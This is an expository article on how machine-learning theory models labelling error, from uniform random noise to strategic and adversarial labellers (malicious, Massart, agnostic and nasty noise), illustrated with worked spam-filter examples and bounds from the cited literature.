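# Imperfect and malicious labellers: how models of labelling error moved from uniform noise to strategic mistakes

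## Labels, labellers and the kinds of error they make

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories: emails into spam and legitimate mail, for instance, or spots on an X-ray into malignant and benign. Programmers rarely write the sorting rule by hand. In supervised learning they give a training algorithm a set of items, each carrying a label that names its category, and the algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those labels and also works on items outside the set. Whoever supplies the labels, a person or another program, is a labeller. (Papers also use annotator, worker and rater.)

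Logistic regression, one of the simplest training methods, shows how a wrong label does damage. It represents each item as a list of numbers called features, such as how often each word occurs in an email. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the email is spam. Training adjusts the weights step by step. In the version that *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) presents, each item pulls on the weights of its features in proportion to its label (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate) minus the classifier's current probability. If the classifier already gives a fraudulent email a 90% probability of being spam, a correct label pulls with strength 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A wrong label pulls in the opposite direction with strength 0.9, nine times as hard, and the procedure doesn't identify it as wrong.

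Developers of spam filters get labels for free, because email users press the spam button for their own convenience. Other labels take much more work. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that marking the individual speech sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself. Active learning is meant to reduce this work by having the learner choose which items to have labelled, typically those it is least certain about. In Settles's illustration, with 400 artificial data points, a classifier reached 70% accuracy from 30 labels on randomly drawn points and 90% from 30 labels on points it had chosen. Because the classifier learns from fewer labels, a wrong one can do more harm. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014), in *Adversarial Active Learning*, point out that active learning also relies on assumptions of its own, which create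 further weaknesses when someone is trying to mislead the classifier.

Theorists usually model the labeller as an oracle, which returns an answer when the learner submits an item. The analysis is the same whether the answer came from a radiologist, a thousand volunteers or a laboratory instrument. This is useful because one rule, specifying how often and on which items the oracle is wrong, captures all the uncertainty about labellers. An oracle that is sometimes wrong is called a noisy oracle. Settles notes that much of the early work on active learning assumed a single oracle that was always right.

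### The missing answer key

Developers usually can't look up the correct label of each item, its ground truth. If they could, they would throw out the wrong answers and have little need to model labelling error. Raykar and colleagues worked on software that analyses medical images, where only a biopsy can establish whether a spot is cancer. Biopsies are expensive, invasive, sometimes dangerous and not always conclusive, so developers train the software on the opinions of several radiologists, who often disagree.

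People mislabel even spam, which looks like an easier case because anyone can read an email. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that people asked to sort messages get 3% to 7% of them wrong, while the best filters, trained and tested on carefully checked labels, get less than 0.5% wrong. Labelling errors distort the measurement of filters as well as their training. Suppose a tester scores a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% against labels that are wrong 6% of the time. The measured error rate will be between 5.5% and 6.5%, depending on how many of the filter's mistakes coincide with the labellers' mistakes. A worse filter, with a true error rate of 1%, could score anywhere from 5% to 7%, and so could appear better.

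Most models of labelling error assume that each item has one correct label. This is a fair assumption for a fraudulent email but a weaker one for a newsletter, since reasonable people can disagree about whether it is spam. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) deals with messages that one user wants and another reports. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) allows the correct label to differ between labellers for tasks like this, or for judging whether a remark is hateful. It also offers a test of whether a given task behaves as though it had one shared truth or many.

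When there is no answer key, the obvious remedy is to ask another labeller. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) found that buying several imperfect labels for the same item can be worthwhile, especially when the buyer chooses the items carefully. At the time, websites had begun to sell small pieces of human work cheaply. Combining the answers into one label is called aggregation. The simplest method is a majority vote; a weighted vote counts some labellers' answers more than others'. Many projects also include gold questions, whose answers the organisers already know, to check how accurate each labeller is.

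Majority voting is appealing because it can produce far fewer errors than a single labeller. Suppose three labellers each mislabel 3% of messages, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same message, which happens with probability 3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³, or about 0.26%. That is fewer than three mistakes per thousand messages, compared with thirty for each labeller alone.

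### Four questions about error

The figure of 0.26% depends on assumptions about whether the error rate is the same for every labeller and every item, whether the three labellers make errors independently of each other, and whether they choose their errors to achieve some aim. The main models of labelling error differ in these assumptions.

Majority voting treats everyone as equally good, and Raykar and colleagues object that novices will outvote a single expert. If an expert who is wrong 3% of the time votes with two novices who are each wrong 40% of the time, the majority is wrong on about 17% of items, compared with 3% for the expert alone. According to Settles, Sheng and colleagues had treated all labellers as equally noisy, but within a year other researchers were estimating a separate error rate for each labeller. Raykar and colleagues split that rate in two, one for truly positive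 items and one for truly negative items, because a radiologist may rarely miss a cancer and yet often raise a false alarm.

They also assumed that neither rate depends on the particular image, and admitted in a footnote that this "is not entirely true", since some radiologists are better with certain kinds of lesion. The assumption matters more when difficulty is spread unevenly. If 940 messages in a thousand are so plain that nobody gets them wrong, and every labeller does no better than a coin toss on the other 60, each labeller is still wrong on 3% of the whole. But taking a majority vote of three labellers no longer helps, because three coin tosses have a wrong majority half the time. About thirty wrong labels survive, as many as one labeller would have left.

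*Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* found that errors in real spam labels depend substantially on the content of the message, and describes the assumption of a uniform error rate as seldom true in practice. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, tried several ways of making filters robust to wrong labels. These methods worked when the experimenters flipped labels at random, but the problem remained hard when the mistakes came from human users.

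Chew and colleagues separate these sources of error by writing the error in a single answer as the sum of three parts, one due to the item, one to the labeller and one to the moment. In their examples, people mark claims as true or false. A labeller without medical training who twice rejects a correct claim about vitamin D and bone fractures shows a stable personal weakness. Someone who correctly agrees that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but denies it on another occasion, was probably tired or distracted. The researchers found evidence of all three parts in a set of language-understanding questions that several people had answered. Some current models also have parameters for both the labeller and the item. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) take theirs from educational testing in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*. In the simplest one, the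 chance of a correct answer rises with the labeller's ability minus the item's difficulty, so the same labeller can be nearly infallible on one item and very unreliable on another.

People most easily forget the assumption that labellers err independently. If our three labellers all mislabel the same thirty messages, the vote leaves the error rate at 3%. Voting can even increase the error rate. The three labellers give 90 wrong answers in total, and a wrong majority needs only two, so an unlucky or deliberate arrangement could produce 45 wrong labels, compared with 30 from any one labeller alone. Raykar and colleagues concede that their radiologists' answers are also correlated, and give the benign example that nearly all of them recognise an advanced cancer. A confusing image could just as well mislead them all. Labellers might also make the same errors because they have the same bad instructions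 or the same owner.

The same people can control both the items being labelled and the accounts that label them. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers had taken over users' accounts and were using them to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the senders carry on for longer. The study identified 1.1 million accounts that the spammers might have controlled. Fatigue and lack of ability can't explain those votes, because the spammers chose them for their effect. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) makes a similar point about systems that learn from conversations with the public, where some users are trolls and bad data depends on which user supplies it.

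Models of labelling error range from uniform noise to strategic mistakes. Uniform noise, known in learning theory as random classification noise, flips every label independently with the same probability. A strategic labeller chooses which items to mislabel so as to cause harm, and labels the rest correctly to keep a good record. A spammer, for example, might do this because an account that only ever vouches for spam looks bad on inspection. The table compares these two extremes with the two kinds of model between them.

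| Model of error | Same rate for every labeller? | Same rate for every item? | Errors independent? | Errors chosen with an aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Per-labeller accuracy | No | Yes, or one rate for each true category | Yes, given the true label | No |
| Item-dependent error | Usually not | No | Only among items of equal difficulty | No |
| Strategic labeller | No | No | Not if several collude | Yes |

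Item-dependent errors can cluster even when labellers work independently. In the coin-tossing example, nobody copied anybody, and the three tosses on any single hard message were independent. But across all thousand messages, one labeller's mistake is a sign that the message was hard, so the others may have got it wrong too. An organiser who doesn't know which messages are hard will therefore see the labellers' errors as correlated.

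### A thousand messages, thirty mistakes

Suppose an email provider has 1,000 messages that labellers must mark as spam or legitimate. Thirty of them come from a single fraud campaign, which sent the same false invoice to 30 people with small changes of wording, so all 30 are spam. Two labellers each label the whole set and each make 30 mistakes. Both are 97% accurate, at the good end of the range that Cormack and Kołcz give for people sorting mail.

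The first labeller's mistakes fall at random. The campaign makes up 3% of the messages, so it should contain about 3% of the errors, or 0.9 of a message. The labeller gets the entire campaign right in about 40% of cases, and passes more than two of the 30 fraudulent messages as legitimate in only about 6%. The second labeller marks all 30 as legitimate and everything else correctly. Chance can't plausibly explain this, because there are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to pick 30 messages from 1,000 and only one of them is the campaign.

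The provider could easily tell the two labellers apart if it had the true labels, but it doesn't. It may be able to estimate each labeller's accuracy, but a scheme that weights votes by overall accuracy gives these two the same weight. The provider would learn slightly more by estimating separate accuracy rates for spam and legitimate mail, since the second labeller's only errors are marking spam as legitimate, but it still wouldn't know which spam that labeller had let through.

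The two cases have very different effects on the filter that the provider trains on these labels. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula for uniform errors. If p is the true probability that a message with certain features is spam, and the labeller flips each label with probability e, then the probability that the labeller marks the message as spam is q = (1 − 2e)p + e. With e at 3%, q is 97% for a message that is certainly spam and 3% for one that is certainly legitimate. For every message, q stays on the same side of 50% as p, so with enough data the filter makes the same decisions as it would with correct labels. Oyen and colleagues show that for two categories this holds until the flip rate reaches one half. They also find that even a few errors can sharply reduce accuracy when they are concentrated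 in a region where they can move the boundary between the categories.

The second labeller is an extreme case, flipping every label inside the campaign and none outside it. For the campaign's messages, q = 1 − p, so q is 0 when p is 1. A filter that fits those labels well will deliver the next false invoice to the inbox and still sort the rest of the mail correctly.

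## One error rate for every answer: uniform noise, 1988 to 2008

Angluin and Laird (1988) introduced uniform noise to learning theory in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. In their model, the labeller flips each label with probability η, the noise rate. They require η to be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information about the truth. Kearns (1998) remarked in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* that experimenters in machine learning also commonly used the model.

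Suppose a programmer has N candidate rules for recognising spam. One of them is right, and the programmer wants to find it from labelled messages. The messages might be unrepresentative, so any guarantee has to allow a small probability of failure, δ. The chosen rule needn't be perfect either, as long as it gets less than a fraction ε of future messages wrong. Valiant introduced this standard, called "probably approximately correct" learning, in 1984.

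If every label is correct, the programmer can discard any rule that gets an example wrong. A rule with an error rate of ε or more survives one example with probability at most 1 − ε, and survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. If there are N candidate rules, then after (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples the chance that any such rule survives is below δ. For 1,000 rules, an error tolerance of 10% and a 5% risk of failure, 100 examples are enough.

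This method fails when some labels are wrong, because a single wrong label makes it discard the right rule. With a noise rate of only 3%, the right rule matches all 100 labels about 5% of the time.

### Counting disagreements

Angluin and Laird's solution is to count how often each rule disagrees with the labels and keep the rule with the fewest disagreements. Consider a rule that is wrong on a fraction d of messages. It disagrees with the label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, which happens with probability d(1 − η), and also when the rule is right and the label is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − d)η. Adding these gives

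d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The right rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. Every other rule disagrees more often, by an amount proportional to its true error rate. Noise shrinks the differences between rules by the factor 1 − 2η but doesn't change their order. On a message where a bad rule and the right one differ, a correct label adds a disagreement to the bad rule's count, while a wrong label adds one to the right rule's count, so the right rule's average advantage is (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η. Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that the order also stays the same when none of the candidates is right, so the best one available still disagrees with the labels least often.

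A finite sample only gives estimates of these disagreement rates. The right rule and a rule with error rate ε are separated by a gap of ε(1 − 2η), and the method is safe if every estimate is within half that gap of its true value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, says that m examples miss this target for any one rule with probability at most 2exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2). Multiplying by N covers all the rules. If we require the result to be no more than δ, we get Angluin and Laird's bound:

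m ≥ 2/(ε²(1 − 2η)²) × ln(2N/δ).

The table applies it to the same 1,000 rules, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Noise rate η | Disagreement rate of the right rule | Disagreement rate of a rule that is wrong on 10% | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | about 2,100 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 26% | about 5,900 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 42% | about 53,000 |

At a noise rate of 0.4, the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to two. A gap one fifth as wide takes 25 times as many examples to detect, because the random error in an average falls only with the square root of the sample size. The bound gives a number of examples that is sufficient but not necessary. At zero noise it gives 2,100, although elimination needed only 100. Angluin and Laird report that Laird had already found a better bound, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

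The bound assumes that the programmer knows η, or at least an upper limit on it. Angluin and Laird show how to find such a limit from the noisy labels. On average, the right rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels and no rule does better, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates estimates η. Their procedure starts with a trial limit of 1/4 and draws a sample. If the lowest observed rate isn't comfortably below the limit, the procedure tries 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to one half and drawing a larger sample each time. With a true rate of 0.2, it would normally stop at 3/8. The programmer would then have to plan for that much noise, which raises the main sample from 5,900 examples to about 34,000.

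So the procedure can measure a labeller's error rate without an answer key, but only if one of the candidate rules is right. Suppose the best candidate is wrong on 5% of messages and the labeller on 20%. The lowest disagreement rate is then 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 23%, and the procedure counts some of the rule's mistakes as the labeller's.

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also take too long. For example, a rule might say that a message is spam if it contains every word on a certain list. Thirty candidate words give more than a billion possible lists. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the best list for an arbitrary set of labels is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the number of words grows. The number of examples needed is much less of a problem, because going from a thousand rules to a billion multiplies the bound by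 only 2.3.

They avoided this problem, for a broader family of rules, by testing each condition separately. If "invoice" belongs on the right list, every message that lacks the word is legitimate, and only a fraction η of those messages carry a spam label by mistake. If the fraction is clearly higher than η, some of the messages must really be spam, so the word does not belong on the list. Thirty such tests replace the search through a billion lists.

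Some rules make the search easy. Diochnos gives the example of rules that depend only on how many features an item has. The learner groups the examples by that number and gives each group the label that most of its members have. Each item has only one label, but the correct labels in a group outnumber the wrong ones.

### Several labels for one item

Buying several labels for the same item applies that vote directly. Suppose an odd number n of labellers each give the correct label with probability p, independently of one another. The majority is right when more than half of them are, and the binomial formula adds up the ways in which that can happen:

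P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k labellers are right. With five labellers and p = 0.7, all five are right with probability 0.168, exactly four with probability 0.360 and exactly three with probability 0.309. The probability that a majority is right is the sum of these, 0.837.

Sheng and colleagues used this formula to work out when extra labels are worth having. At p = 0.7, going from one label to three raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%, and eleven labels raise it to 92.2%. At p = 0.9, three labels already give 97.2%, so more labels can add little. When p is below one half, adding labels makes the majority vote less accurate. At p = 0.4, the vote is right 35.2% of the time with three labellers and 31.7% with five. Sheng and colleagues also tried three labellers with evenly spaced accuracies. If the middle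 labeller is right 70% of the time, their formula implies that the vote beats the best labeller only if the best labeller's accuracy is below about 79%.

An organiser who can afford one more label can buy it for a new item or for one that is already labelled. Sheng and colleagues separate the cost of a label from the cost of preparing an item. For instance, to train a program to recognise when two web pages describe the same product, someone first has to extract the product details from both pages, which may cost more than asking a person whether they match.

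Combining the voting formula with Angluin and Laird's bound gives a rough idea of the trade-off between preparing more items and buying more labels for each. If labellers are right 70% of the time, the bound requires about 13,200 items with one label each, using the same tolerances as before. With three labels per item, it requires about 6,600 items and 19,700 labels. The organiser prepares about 6,700 fewer items but buys about 6,500 more labels, so repeated labelling saves money once preparing an item costs about as much as a label. If labellers are right 90% of the time, preparing an item would have to cost about four times as much as a label.

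On this calculation, triple labelling is never worthwhile when items are free. But Sheng and colleagues found that repeated labelling is sometimes better even then. They replaced the true labels in 12 datasets, each with between 958 and 8,598 examples, with new ones that were correct with a chosen probability. Then they trained decision trees, which classify an item through a series of checks on its features, and tested them on examples with correct labels. The results probably differ because the bound describes an ideal search through a fixed set of rules, whereas the benefit of another example to a real training program depends on how much the program has already learned. Once new items improve it little, cleaner labels may help more.

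When preparing items cost something, even simply labelling every item several times could bring a considerable advantage. Choosing carefully which items to relabel helps further, because a third label is more useful on an item with two conflicting labels than a thirteenth is on an item with twelve identical ones. But the experimenters generated their labels from the uniform model, so the results don't test whether people's errors follow it.

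In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to do five language tasks that already had expert answers. They collected ten answers per item. In one task, the workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions on a scale from 0 to 100, and for how positive or negative each headline was. Six experts had rated the same headlines. The researchers measured how closely one expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other five, then asked how many workers' ratings they had to average to do as well.

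Matching an expert took four workers on average across all seven ratings. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short, with a correlation of 0.689 against 0.711 for an expert. The target was lower for anger and surprise, because the experts disagreed a good deal about them, than for fear, the emotion on which they agreed most. Most workers may have misread fear in the same way, which averaging can't correct.

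The researchers paid $2 for 7,000 ratings. Counting four workers as one expert, each dollar bought the equivalent of 875 expert ratings. Voting also worked well on the other tasks. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, the majority of ten was right on 89.7% of a sample of 100 pairs, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% and 96% of different parts of the collection. When workers chose the meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages, their majority differed from the expert answer once, by nine votes to one, and the expert turned out to be wrong.

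Snow and colleagues also saw that some workers were very accurate, others careless, and a few gave very noisy answers. A single value of p can't describe such a group. The Dawid-Skene model, which estimates a separate set of error rates for each labeller, had existed since 1979.

### An expert and a fallible labeller

An organiser who can hire both perfect and imperfect labellers must decide which to ask about each item. Donmez and Carbonell brought this choice into active learning in 2008 with two oracles. *Exploiting Counter-Examples for Active Learning with Partial labels* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes one oracle as always giving the correct label and the other as giving a wrong label with a fixed probability.

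Angluin and Laird's bound suggests that a learner drawing items at random needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels from an oracle with error rate η as from a perfect one. If the items themselves cost nothing, a perfect label is therefore worth about 2.8 labels from an oracle that is wrong 20% of the time, and 25 from one that is wrong 40% of the time.

An active learner picks the items it is least certain about. With a fixed error rate, the fallible oracle is as reliable on these items as on easy ones, but people may well find the same items hard. Zhang and colleagues mention later work that replaced the fixed rate with an oracle that returned noisy labels for items on which the classifier had low confidence.

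### Why more data cures uniform noise

Uniform noise is benign because it weakens the evidence for the right rule without turning it into evidence for a wrong one. This depends on the assumption that every item has the same chance of being mislabelled, whatever it contains. The errors are also assumed to be independent, so they average out as the sample grows, but this only helps if the average points to the right rule.

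If the labelling error rate varies, with rate η(x) on item x, the right rule's average advantage over a bad rule is 1 − 2η(x) on each item where they differ. As long as the rate is below one half everywhere, all these advantages are positive and the right rule still has the fewest disagreements with the labels on average. But two wrong rules can be ranked in the wrong order. A rule that is wrong on 10% of messages, all with a labelling error rate of 0.45, disagrees with the labels only one percentage point more often than the right rule does. A rule that is wrong on 5% of messages, all with a labelling error rate of 0.1, disagrees four points more often, so the first rule looks better although it makes twice as many mistakes.

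If the error rate is above one half on some items, the right rule can disagree with more labels than a wrong rule does. Angluin and Laird give an example with two items, both positive. The first makes up 10% of the data, and the labeller gets it wrong 60% of the time. The second makes up the other 90%, with an error rate of 48%. The right rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that calls the first item negative disagrees with 47.2%. The average error rate is below one half, as the uniform model requires, but more data makes it more certain that the wrong rule will have fewer disagreements.

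The method also works when an adversary chooses which labels to flip, provided that the adversary can choose only among items selected at random. Diochnos sets out a theorem by Sloan showing that the number of examples that suffices under uniform noise also suffices here. Each time the adversary leaves a selected label correct, the right rule has one fewer disagreement, and a bad rule has at most one fewer. Malicious noise, where the adversary may replace the whole example, is much more damaging.

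A filter that sorts all 1,000 messages correctly disagrees with 30 labels from the labeller who passed the whole fraud campaign as legitimate. The method of fewest disagreements instead picks a filter that lets the campaign through and sorts everything else correctly, because that filter disagrees with none of the labels.

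## Errors chosen by an adversary: learning theory from 1985 to 2026

*Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) considered much more damaging errors than the uniform noise Angluin and Laird proposed three years later. In its model, which learning theorists call malicious noise, the learner receives a correctly labelled example with probability 1 − η. Otherwise an adversary chooses both the item and the label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the right rule, how often each kind of item occurs and everything the learner has computed so far.

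Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988, with a fuller version in 1993), argue that the model is useful even when nobody intends harm. Faulty transmission equipment may corrupt only a few examples, but in ways that no simple probability model describes. A guarantee against the worst possible errors covers these errors too. However, such guarantees hold only at low noise rates, as Valiant had suspected.

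### Two truths that produce the same data

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε if the malicious noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For ε = 10%, that noise rate is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. Diochnos gives a short version of the proof that needs only two items and two candidate rules.

Suppose that 90% of mail is copies of a newsletter and 10% is copies of an invoice. Two rules both correctly classify the newsletter as legitimate, but one classifies the invoice as spam and the other classifies it as legitimate. A filter that gets the invoice wrong has an error rate of at least 10%, so a learner with a guaranteed error rate below 10% has to get the invoice right.

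On each of its turns, the adversary supplies a copy of the invoice with the wrong label. At a noise rate of one in eleven, 1,100 examples contain on average 1,000 honest ones, of which 100 are correctly labelled invoices. The other 100 examples are mislabelled invoices from the adversary.

| What the learner receives | If the invoice is really spam | If the invoice is really legitimate |
|---|---|---|
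| 900 newsletters labelled legitimate | Honest | Honest |
| 100 invoices labelled spam | Honest | From the adversary |
| 100 invoices labelled legitimate | From the adversary | Honest |

The learner sees the same counts in both cases, and more data only confirms that half the invoices are labelled spam and half legitimate. Any method that usually picks the right rule when invoices are spam will therefore usually pick the wrong one when they are legitimate.

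The general formula comes from making the two kinds of labelled invoice equally common. The honest kind makes up a fraction (1 − η)ε of the data and the adversary's kind a fraction η, so the two are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). An adversary who controls more examples than that can make the extra ones honest.

This mix of mail is very odd, but a learner in this theory has to cope with any mix. In *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) point out that a slight variant of the construction gives the same limit when the items are spread evenly over a sphere, so the limit isn't just a product of the odd mix.

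Learners can tolerate uniform noise at any rate below one half. Under Angluin and Laird's bound, about 212,000 examples are enough to get the error rate below 10% even if the labeller flips 45% of the labels, given 1,000 candidate rules and a 5% risk of failure. No number of examples is enough to reach that error rate if the noise is malicious and its rate is 9.1%.

The adversary gains this advantage by choosing the item as well as the label. If it could change only the labels, 990 of the 1,100 messages would be newsletters and 110 would be invoices, and its turns would fall on one in eleven of each. It could then mislabel 90 newsletters and ten invoices, but correct labels would still outnumber false ones by 900 to 90 among the newsletters and 100 to ten among the invoices.

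### The error that more data can't remove

Solving the formula for ε shows that the lowest error rate a learner can guarantee at noise rate η is η/(1 − η), or about 3.1% when η is 3%.

With enough data, the method of fewest disagreements gets as close to this floor as we like. The right rule disagrees only with the adversary's examples, which make up a fraction η of the data. A rule with true error rate d disagrees with a fraction d of the honest examples, or (1 − η)d of the data, even if it agrees with every example the adversary supplied. So the right rule has fewer disagreements than any rule with d greater than η/(1 − η).

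However, this method can need a great deal of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that, for some mixes of items, the number of examples required grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance between the noise rate and the limit. With a target error of 10%, raising the noise rate from 8.1% to 8.6% roughly halves Δ, which roughly quadruples the minimum number of examples.

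Kearns and Li also found that learners tolerate much less noise if they see only one kind of example, as a filter would if it learned only from messages that users had reported as spam. For example, a rule might call a message spam if it contains every word on a list drawn from 30 candidate words. With ε at 10%, a learner can reliably learn such a rule from positive examples alone only if the malicious noise rate is below ε/29, or about 0.34%. With only positive examples, even uniform noise must stay below ε/(1 + ε), at least if the learner knows only an upper limit on the noise rate. Without legitimate mail for comparison, a legitimate message reported by mistake looks like a rare kind of spam.

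### What each adversary controls

Labellers seldom control the items, so several models let the adversary change only labels. The mildest is Massart noise, in which the probability of a flip varies from item to item, up to a cap below one half. The right rule still disagrees with the fewest labels on average, and Angluin and Laird's bound holds with the cap in place of η. If a labeller marks 45% of the messages in a fraud campaign as legitimate and makes no other mistakes, enough examples will still show that the campaign is spam. But Massart noise does not cover a labeller who marks the whole campaign as legitimate, because the flip probability on those messages is 100%.

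Adversarial label noise, which theorists also call agnostic noise, includes this labeller. The adversary may mislabel any items, with any probability, as long as no more than a fraction η of all labels are wrong. It must choose its plan before seeing the examples.

Such an adversary can cause errors on more messages than it mislabels. Suppose that 60 messages in 1,000 are copies of one invoice, and the adversary mislabels 30 of them. The learner sees 30 labels of each kind, so it can't tell which label is correct and could get all 60 wrong. In general, a learner that must produce a fixed rule can't guarantee an error rate below 2η (Blanc, 2026, *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*).

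He also warns that some researchers measure error under this kind of noise by comparing the learner's rule with the truth, while others compare it with the corrupted labels. By the second measure, a filter that lets a whole fraud campaign through can get a perfect score if the labeller also passed it as legitimate.

Nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, gives the adversary the most power. The adversary sees the complete set of clean examples, picks about a fraction η of them and replaces those with anything it likes. At a noise rate of 3%, it could remove all 30 messages of a fraud campaign from a set of 1,000, so the learner would never see the campaign. A malicious adversary with the same noise rate would, on average, be able to replace only one of the 30.

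The table compares the models at a noise rate of 3%. It also includes the variant that Sloan proved a theorem about, in which the adversary decides whether to flip the labels of randomly selected items.

| Model | Who decides which examples are open to corruption? | What can change? | Lowest error rate that a fixed rule can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Chance | Label | As low as we like |
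| Massart noise | Chance, with a different rate for each item | Label | As low as we like |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance | Label, if the adversary wishes | As low as we like |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Item and label | 3.1% |
| Adversarial label noise | The adversary, before seeing the data | Label | 6% |
| Nasty noise | The adversary, after seeing the data | Item and label | 6% |

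In the worst case, an adversary who can only change labels, but can choose which ones, does more harm than the malicious adversary, who can invent whole messages but has to wait for a random turn. Each wrong label the first adversary gives the invoice replaces a correct one, whereas the malicious adversary adds wrong labels and leaves almost all the correct ones in place.

### Does it help to see the data first?

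The floors in the table assume the learner has unlimited time. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) compares the two models for learners that must finish in a reasonable time. The answer depends on whether the learner knows in advance how often each kind of item occurs.

If a learner has to work for every mix of items, nasty noise is hardly any harder to handle than malicious noise. The researchers show how to convert an efficient learner with error rate ε under malicious noise into an efficient one with error rate of about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. At a noise rate of 3%, an error rate of 3.1% becomes 6%, which matches the table.

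The argument splits nasty noise into two steps, removing some honest examples and adding corrupt ones. A learner that tolerates malicious noise can handle the additions. Removing examples has the same effect as changing the mix of items, and this learner works for any mix. However, it is then accurate on the altered mix rather than the original, and the extra η allows for the difference. The nasty adversary also sees the data before it acts, but a theorem from 2025 shows that this gives it little advantage.

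Guarantees for malicious noise therefore carry over to nasty noise. For example, Kearns and Li showed how to adapt any efficient learner that needs m clean examples to tolerate malicious noise at a rate of roughly (ln m)/m, which is about 0.7% for 1,000 examples. At that rate, about one in every thousand samples of that size contains no errors, so the learner can run on many samples and test the results to find a good one. Blanc and colleagues' conversion gives a similar guarantee for nasty noise.

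A common way to make a learner more dependable is to train it on several separate parts of the data and compare the results on a part held back for testing. They show that this can fail under nasty noise, because the adversary sees all the parts together and can coordinate its changes across them, so their conversion uses a different method.

If the learner knows the mix of items and relies on it, nasty noise can be far harder to handle than malicious noise. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an efficient learner can handle some families of rules with malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient learner can reach even 51% accuracy on them with nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. Such families exist for any other ratio between the two rates.

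In this construction, each rule contains a secret binary key. The labels of one group of items spell out the key, with each digit repeated on many items. The labels of the remaining items look random without the key. A malicious adversary can't choose which clean examples to remove, so if it adds an item with a false digit, the learner sees the same item with two different labels and can detect the tampering. The keys are written in a code that lets the learner fill in many such digits. A nasty adversary can choose which examples to remove, so it can replace a one with a zero without leaving a contradiction. Since the encoded keys contain few ones, it can replace them all, and the learner then sees only zeros, whatever the key was.

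Some learners ignore contradictions of this kind. If we add two copies of an item with opposite labels, every rule disagrees with exactly one of them, so the method of fewest disagreements gives the same result. The two labels also cancel in a majority vote. The researchers could limit the gap for such learners. If one tolerates malicious noise at rate η, they can adapt it to tolerate nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The factor of two arises because a nasty adversary can replace an honest example directly, while a malicious adversary needs two false examples, one to cancel the honest example and another to replace it.

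Blanc and colleagues call the family of rules with secret keys artificial and don't know whether any natural task has such a large gap. But the example shows that two conflicting labels for one item can be informative, and that a learner loses this information if it keeps only the balance of votes.

### Predicting with a coin toss

In the example with two truths, any fixed rule gets each invoice wrong under one of the two truths. A filter that tosses a coin for each invoice gets half of them wrong under either truth, so its error rate is 5%, below the 10% target. Kearns and Li wrote that their results also covered rules that predict at random, but their argument fails for the coin toss, and Blanc describes their limit as applying only to fixed rules.

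In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that random predictions could at best halve the floor on error, η/(1 − η). They could reach this level only with more examples than there are possible items, so that the learner could memorise the labels. With a more realistic number of examples, they lowered the floor by only one seventh, using a search that looked too slow to be practical. They asked whether anyone could do better.

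Blanc's algorithm achieves the full reduction with a reasonable amount of data. It keeps a weighted group of candidate rules and uses their vote on a message to set the probability of answering "spam". If the vote is evenly split, the algorithm tosses a fair coin. If two thirds of the weight is for spam, the theory allows any probability from 75% to 100%, so the predictions are more decisive than the vote.

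The algorithm then finds the candidate rule under which these predictions would be least accurate, which amounts to a weighted search for the rule with the fewest disagreements. If the predictions would be too inaccurate under that candidate, the algorithm gives it more weight and repeats the search. Once no such candidate remains, the predictions are accurate enough whichever rule is right. The number of rounds is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is now the amount by which we allow the error rate to exceed the new floor.

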